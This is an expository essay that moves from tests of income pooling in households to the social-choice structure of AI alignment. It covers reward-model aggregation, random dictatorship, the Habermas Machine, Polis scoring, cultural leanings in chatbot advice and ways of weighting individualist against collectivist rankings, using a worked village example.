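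Blow, Walker and Zhu (2007), in *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?*, studied the years from 1980 to 2000, when mothers received the benefit in 99% of two-parent households. They found that parents spent extra child benefit differently from other income, and mostly on adults. They estimate that as much as half of an additional pound went on alcohol. Only unexpected changes in the benefit had this effect. Blow and colleagues infer that parents protect spending on their children from unexpected changes in income, so spending on adults falls with losses and rises with gains.

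Researchers found that the source of income affects spending by single parents about as much as it affects spending by couples. A single mother has no partner to bargain with, so this effect alone doesn't show that two adults are competing for control. To test for that, economists need to change who receives the money while keeping everything else the same.

To test whether households pool their income, recent experiments randomly assign a cash transfer to either the husband or the wife. Jayachandran and Voena report that most older studies rejected income pooling, but that these experiments generally do not. In Burkina Faso, Kenya and Morocco, it made little difference which parent received the money. In North Macedonia, households spent more on food when the woman received it.

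This gives some support to the unitary model, but many of the experiments were too small to detect moderate differences. Naming a woman as the recipient also may not give her control of the money. In Morocco, 70% of male recipients collected the money alone, compared with a third of female recipients. Pollak, who co-wrote the British study, has since argued that unearned income has received more attention than its small share of family budgets warrants.

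### What pooling would show

A couple can also pool their income without having anything like a common utility function. Suppose Ana and Ben have £100 between them. Each decides separately how much to contribute to their home, and each one's utility is their private spending multiplied by the couple's total spending on the home. Each contributes until their private spending equals that total. If Ana has £60 and Ben £40, she contributes about £26.70 and he contributes about £6.70. If they have £50 each, both contribute about £16.70. Either way, they spend about £33.30 on the home and each has about £33.30 left.

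Ana and Ben pass the test because their spending doesn't depend on who has the money. Yet each is acting alone. If they agreed to spend £50 on the home and £25 each on themselves, each one's utility would rise from about 1,111 to 1,250. Team reasoners would make that agreement, but pooling gives us no evidence that Ana and Ben have done so.

Pooling is also compatible with domination. If Ben makes every decision and his preferences are consistent, the household will behave as if it had one utility function, his. A couple who agreed on their shares when they married, and always keep to them, will also ignore a later change in who receives a benefit, however much their preferences differ.

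Some researchers have therefore tried to measure influence directly. In an experiment in China that Jayachandran and Voena describe, husbands and wives chose between money now and money later, first separately and then together. Comparing the two sets of choices, the researchers estimated that wives had on average 67% as much weight as their husbands, and that the husband had more influence in 99% of households. The estimates assume that a joint decision reflects a weighted average of the spouses' patience, and they cover only one kind of decision.

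Other studies estimate how much of a couple's spending goes to each partner. In the studies of low- and middle-income countries that Jayachandran and Voena collected, the woman's share ranges from 38% to 55%, and more than two thirds of the estimates are below half. In Great Britain, the woman's share rose by 12 to 13 percentage points between 1978 and 2019, to about half, according to *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025). As a result, inequality there grew less between individuals than between households.

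The collective model has no term for the good of the household itself. The shared good Q counts only through what it does for each member. An economist who thought that a marriage could do well or badly in its own right could add one, but spending records would not reveal its size. Ana and Ben might pay for a holiday to save their marriage because the marriage has a good of its own that they both serve, or because each of them would be miserable if it ended, and the records would show the same spending in either case.

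## AI systems for people who disagree about whose welfare counts

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, but these choices do not show whose welfare people had in mind. Someone who prefers an answer that would keep a village going may be thinking of herself, her neighbours or the village, but her choice looks the same in each case. Household spending similarly does not show whether a couple is serving their marriage or only each other.

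### What training on comparisons assumes

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People known as annotators or raters see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a single score, and then adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

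P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the score. If two thirds of raters choose y, the gap between the scores that fits best is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that fitting one score to all raters' answers treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared standard. If people really want different things, this method aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way. It also ignores how much people care. The gap between the two scores is 0.69 whether the outvoted third are mildly annoyed or stand to lose their homes. According to *MixDPO* (2026), even methods that allow people to prefer different things generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

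Halpern and colleagues identify the aggregation rule the reward model uses when it has unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. It ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the share of comparisons an answer would win against a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose an assistant can recommend Stay, Leave or Bind, and the raters, Ana, Ben and Caro, each choose according to their own well-being in the original village table.

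| | Wins against Stay | Wins against Leave | Wins against Bind | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | – | 0 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Leave | 1 | – | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Bind | 2/3 | 2/3 | – | 0.67 |

Leave and Bind tie. If the developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, as many developers do, Bind wins, as it did when the villagers voted by majority.

The tie is also easy to break by accident, because chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer. If the raters also see a second wording of Stay, Leave rises to 0.78 and Bind remains at 0.67. If they see a second wording of Bind instead, Bind scores 0.61 and Leave 0.56. The assistant's recommendation for Caro could therefore depend on how many ways it phrased each alternative.

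The next step in training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard formula, it multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by e^(t × gap), where gap is the difference in their scores and t is how hard the developers push towards high scores. At t = 5, a gap of ln 2 multiplies the odds by 32. Two answers that were equally likely before this step then appear about 97% and 3% of the time, although a third of the raters preferred the rarer one.

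The result also depends on who the raters are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the chatbot follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. If no rater has lived in a village like Ana's, the villagers' attachment to it will not directly affect the scores.

### Which kinds of group welfare training can include

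The method can take a group's good into account when raters care about it. If Ana, Ben and Caro all prefer answers that help the village survive, those answers will usually get higher scores.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that standard training can violate even a unanimous preference. If an answer's score has to be a weighted sum of its features, training can rank that answer below one that every rater likes less. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes their remedy, a different way of choosing the weights that respects unanimous and majority preferences. It is based on Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

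A group good that no rater reports is harder to account for. A model in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and society's utility is a weighted average of these individual utilities. The paper uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the averaging.

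Suppose one feature records whether the village survives. If Ana gives it a weight of 2 and Ben and Caro give it 0, its average weight is 2/3. If all three give it 0, the average is 0 no matter how much influence the developers give each person.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow guarantees to groups. They define a group's preference as the weighted sum of its members' preferences, so their view of groups is still reductive. A developer could use the same mathematics to add the village as one more participant with its own preferences, like the fourth member in the extension of Harsanyi's theorem. But somebody would have to decide what the village prefers.

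Developers could also write the group good into the model's instructions. In *constitutional AI*, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and one principle could be to value the survival of small languages even if no rater does. Like Bergson's original function, the list can include anything its author thinks important. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is itself a product of aggregation, because people have to agree on what it includes and on what to do when the principles conflict.

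### What four sets of real choices show

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled answers has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The result assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it gives answers with their fitted probabilities rather than being pushed further towards high-scoring ones. If raters never make mistakes and each has the same influence on every question, the rule is a *random dictatorship*. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a person's answer matters only when that person is picked.

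The drawback of choosing a dictator at random is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 users would each gain one point from an app that works only in the national language, while 10 dialect speakers would each lose 50. The total loss is 500 points and the total gain is 90, but a random dictator chooses the app 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the welfare loss from this kind of mistake has no upper limit.

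They then estimated the loss with real choices from four earlier projects, comparing an equal-chance random dictatorship with the rule that maximises total welfare.

| Dataset | What people chose between | New choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | patients who need a kidney | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | chatbot answers | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | recipients of donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
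| Moral Machine | groups to save in a traffic accident | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest where majorities were largest. People choosing between kidney patients mostly agreed about which features counted in a patient's favour but differed over how much each should count. In Moral Machine, people often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The Moral Machine model predicted choices only slightly better than a coin toss, so its estimate of the loss is weak. The method also estimates the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they choose. A careless rater therefore appears to have weaker preferences than a careful one, and the totals depend on comparing preference strength across raters.

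None of the datasets directly tests for a group good. In 412 Food Rescue, the features include a recipient's size and the level of poverty, so the 19 participants could weigh facts about a community. But they might have done so only because poverty is bad for the people who live there.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from the 2,387 raters in Community Alignment to compare each person's welfare with what they would have got if a coin toss had decided every question. Some people did worse than that under pooled training, random dictatorship and even the rule with the highest total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this by giving extra weight to anyone who would have fallen below it. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because meeting a few people's preferences lowered everyone else's welfare.

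### Systems that combine views openly

Developers can also choose an aggregation rule and state it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider a system that sets taxes and public spending. They call it aligned only if it always maximises the social welfare it expects in future, with later welfare counting for less. They measure social welfare by a *power mean*:

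W = ((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q)/n)^(1/q).

When q is 1, this is the ordinary average. As q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as q falls towards minus infinity it approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

If the u's are the villagers' original well-being figures, no value of q can rank Stay above Leave, because everyone has 6 in Leave and 5 in Stay. Berdoz and Wattenhofer state that facts other than utilities can only break ties. They also assume that the members of society and their utilities never change, so their model cannot represent a policy that makes the villagers stop caring about their village.

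*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early language model built around such a family of rules at the AI company DeepMind. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft. A welfare function then combined these predicted ratings, with settings that ranged from taking the average to using only the least satisfied member's rating.

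The setting can change which draft wins. Suppose three people would rate one draft 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average (5.33 against 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (5 against 4.61) and the higher minimum.

People preferred the system's statements to those of a model without this training more than 70% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statements. This suggests the statements reflected what people had written and were not just vague enough to please everybody.

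Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system's successor, the *Habermas Machine* (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The machine predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses these rankings in a simulated election, with a voting rule that can't be swayed by adding near-copies of a draft. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion.

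That is a modest advantage over the mediators, and greater agreement does not make a conclusion correct. The system also has no separate information about how the group is doing. A statement that "we" should save the village would reflect what the members think, as a village council's vote would.

Polis, a website for large public consultations, uses opinion groups more directly. Participants vote on short statements that other participants have written, and software groups together people who vote alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues described its *group-informed consensus* score in *Polis* (2021). The score multiplies the rates of agreement in the different groups, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes:

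score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

Suppose there are 800 people in one group and 200 in another. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The score therefore favours statements that have support in both groups. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used this score to select principles for a chatbot from the votes of about 1,000 Americans.

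As with other two-stage rules, the result depends on how people are divided into groups. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller scores 0.27, beating one with 60% and 40%, which scores 0.24. If the software splits the smaller group into two identical halves, the second statement wins by 0.096 to 0.081, although no votes have changed. A Polis group is also a set of people who vote alike and need not be a community. Dialect speakers who disagree with each other may be placed in different groups, leaving no group that represents their language.

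### Whether chatbots favour the individual

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice take no part in these procedures. If the chatbot's answers already favour individual or collective goals, they may influence people's views even if no one chose that bias.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, both gave more collectively minded answers in Chinese than in English. They asked the models to rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a further test with two insurance slogans. GPT leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English.

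*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports a similar difference in practical advice. When researchers described a friend with signs of depression to ChatGPT-4o, it put the likelihood of recommending a therapist at an average of 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. This shows that language can affect advice, but a person can both see a therapist and care about their family.

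In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to reproduce Lu's results with eight models in four main experiments of 30 to 60 items each. Language had no significant overall effect in any of them, though it affected a few models on particular tasks, including GPT on two and ERNIE on one. Sun and Wang conclude that the tendencies are not stable.

Sun and Wang could not repeat the test exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their questions. Their test also differed in ways that could have hidden an effect. The models had to explain their ratings, which may have changed the ratings. In one experiment, the instructions in both languages told the model to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made the answers in English more like those in Chinese, so this one could have removed the difference Sun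 and Wang were looking for.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested advice more directly. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and ageing parents, with users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). He then subtracted each country's score, based on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs.

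| | Average gap between advice and survey score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.46 |
| All three, users from Nigeria | +1.85 |
| All three, users from India | +0.82 |
| All three, users from Japan | −0.43 |

The survey scores are not a reliable standard for judging these gaps, which appear to show that chatbots are too individualist for most countries and too collectivist for Japan. The labels in the study don't match the survey's questionnaire. The study uses Question 71 for attitudes to authority, but that question is about how much confidence people have in their government. It uses Question 45 for divorce, but that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Few people in Japan think it would, and the study counts this as approval of divorce. The mistake would also explain why China scores 1.00 on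 "authority" and Mexico 5.00, which would otherwise mean that everyone in China is completely collectivist on the subject and everyone in Mexico completely individualist.

The results that don't use the survey are more believable. One of the two judges gave the advice an average of about 4 out of 5 for individualism and 4.6 for emphasis on personal autonomy. However, the judges were language models, and their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The wording of the dilemmas also matters. In one, a newly married woman whose family expects her to stay at home says, "I do not want to give up my career." Advice that supports her may only reflect what she said.

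The language of the conversation made little difference once the user had named a country. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice less individualist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. These studies give some reason to think that chatbots favour personal choice, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

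### What the systems should aim at

A chatbot that matched each country's average opinion might still give bad advice. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. He considered three ways to find such principles: identifying values that different cultures already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

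This approach suits the dispute about groups because people don't have to settle the philosophical question first. But the procedure can't be completely neutral, because it must either give one vote to each person and none to a people, which concedes an important point to individualists, or give the people a vote too, which concedes that point to collectivists.

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. If Caro asks a directly aligned assistant to help her find a job in the city, it does so. But if it helps every young villager in the same way, the school may close. No single user has much reason to prevent this, so Korinek and Balwit think social alignment depends on laws and norms as well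 as better engineering. An individualist can count the harm to the families who remain, so the argument does not require the village to have welfare of its own.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects combined preferences as the target for AI systems. It argues that people's stated preferences may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable, that finding what best satisfies everyone's preferences is impractical, and that people would have reason to misreport their preferences. It proposes that each system instead follow standards that fit its role, and that everyone with a stake should agree on those standards.

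This would resolve some conflicts. Caro's personal assistant should serve Caro, much as her lawyer would. A planning tool for the village council could consider the village's future, because that is part of the council's job. But people still have to agree on the planning tool's standards, and the villagers may disagree about them. They also have to decide who has a stake, and children who might have grown up speaking the dialect cannot attend the meeting.

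Other writers begin with relationships. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi draws on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". He argues that AI ethics relies too much on a picture of people as separate, rational individuals, and so misses harms to the relationships that make them who they are. Social choice theory can partly represent these harms by counting relationships as part of each person's well-being, as in the discussion of Taylor. Mhlambi might reply that this still treats the individual as complete before the relationship begins.

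Indigenous organisations have made more specific demands. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for Indigenous peoples to benefit collectively from data about them and to have authority over its use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from volunteers in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It keeps control of the data under a licence based on guardianship and has refused to give the data to large technology companies.

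Collective authority of this kind doesn't require measuring the group's good. It settles who decides, just as a country's right to govern itself doesn't depend on how well the country is doing. It can also prevent a harm that individual consent would miss. Each volunteer might happily license an hour of speech to a company for a small fee, but together they would have given up control of their language's main technology. An individualist can accept the arrangement for the sake of the speakers and a collectivist for the sake of the language, though they may disagree later if most speakers want to sell.

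### Weighing an individualist ranking against a collectivist one

Suppose a developer wants to build both views into one planning tool and gives the individualist ranking a weight of 0.6 and the collectivist ranking 0.4. These weights could be the shares of users who hold each view, or the developer's confidence in each. The individualist adds up the villagers' original well-being figures, so Leave beats Stay by 18 to 15. The collectivist adds λ*g*, where *g* is 10 in Stay and 0 in Leave.

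| | Individualist lead for Leave | Collectivist lead for Stay | Leads after weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 18 − 15 = 3 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 1.8 against 0.8 | Leave |
| λ = 1 | 18 − 15 = 3 | 25 − 18 = 7 | 1.8 against 2.8 | Stay |

The result changes at λ = 0.75. Individualists think the village should not count at all, so they cannot say which value of λ is right. Collectivists can say how much they would sacrifice for the village, but their answers may differ, and there is no independent measure of *g* to settle the disagreement.

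Agreeing on λ would not be enough, because the calculation also assumes that a point in one ranking is worth the same as a point in the other. A collectivist could multiply all her scores by 3 without changing her ranking, but at λ = 0.5 this would raise her weighted lead for Stay to 2.4, enough to beat the individualist's 1.8. People's well-being seems a natural common unit, but someone who thinks the death of a language is among the worst things that can happen may deny that it treats each view fairly.

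The calculation is also less of a compromise than it appears. If W is the sum of the villagers' well-being, then

0.6W + 0.4(W + λ*g*) = W + 0.4λ*g*.

The developer has adopted the collectivist's formula with a smaller λ. At λ = 1, the tool recommends Stay even though Ana, Ben and Caro would all be better off in Leave. An individualist who accepted a weight of 0.6 hoping to avoid this result would have reason to feel cheated.

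A developer could instead stretch each ranking so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. If Stay and Leave are the only options, Leave then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 whenever λ is above 0.3. But adding an irrelevant third option can reverse this result. Suppose the tool must also rank Flood, in which the village ends and everyone's well-being is 0. Nobody would choose Flood, but it sets the bottom of both scales. At λ = 1, Leave's lead on the individualist's scale shrinks to 3/18, and Stay's lead on the collectivist's scale shrinks to 7/25. After weighting, Stay wins by 0.112 to 0.1. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed other ways to put theories on a common scale, but these are also value judgments.

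Pooled training avoids the question by counting how many raters prefer each option. If 60% prefer Leave, Leave gets the higher score whether λ is 0.5 or 100. One advantage is that collectivists have no reason to exaggerate. If the tool instead asked them for their λ and used the answers, those who favoured Stay could get their way by reporting 1 instead of 0.5. The drawback of a vote is that they can't show how much is at stake.

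### Settings, guarantees, deliberation and disclosure

One practical response is to give different communities different settings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that learn a separate reward function for each person or subgroup. It also explains why a single system has trouble serving everyone. Under some conditions, the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user, but developers may need to know each rater's type to find it, and they often do not.

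Someone must choose a community's setting. If a company bases it on nationality or language, nobody in the community has endorsed it, and the guess will often be wrong because people in the same country differ so much. If the village council chooses, Ana and Ben can decide for Caro. She might then ask for help with a job application and get a talk about loyalty. Letting users privately override the setting protects her, and this seems clearly right for personal advice. It does not help with shared decisions, such as whether to close the village school, because the same outcome applies to everyone.

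Guarantees for each member do not require anyone to speak for the group. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum ahead of pluralism and admit that this excludes many preferences people have. Such a minimum helps dissenters most, because a dissenter like Caro does not have to persuade her neighbours or even tell them what she wants.

The effect of a guaranteed minimum depends greatly on what it guarantees. The minimum that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested protects people's preferences, whatever they are. If Ben's strongest wish is for Caro to stay, the system counts him as harmed when she leaves and gives his wish extra weight. Specific protections are safer. For example, an assistant could always give honest information about moving away and never report a user's plans to relatives or the council. These rules restrict what a community can do to its members,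 but they don't help a village that everyone wants to leave.

When people have to make a decision together, deliberation gives dissenters more influence than a vote among fixed options. With the Habermas Machine, Caro could criticize the draft and see whether the revision addressed her criticism, though she could still lose. Because the participants speak for the group, the result depends heavily on who they are, as it did when Bakker and colleagues left out some people's opinions. A discussion about the dialect could include people who have moved away, or only those who remain, and the two groups might reach opposite conclusions. Whoever chooses the participants therefore has some of the power they would have had if they had chosen λ.

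The easiest option is disclosure. A developer could publish who the raters were, how much weight each group of raters had, what minimum each person is guaranteed, and whether any term represents the good of a group. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that pooled training already contains choices like these, and that stating them allows people to object. They do not settle who should make the choices. Disclosure would tell the villagers who has been speaking for the village, but it would not appoint a spokesperson.

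How a dissenter can use this information depends on what other tools are available. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's values can use a different chatbot. If a small language has only one speech tool, its speakers need a way to complain to whoever controls it, whether that is a company or their own community's council. Publishing the rule also makes it easier to catch mistakes about why a tool recommends something. If the council's tool recommends keeping everyone in the village, Caro can check whether this is because the villagers would be better off, because most of them voted for it, or because someone set λ to 1.
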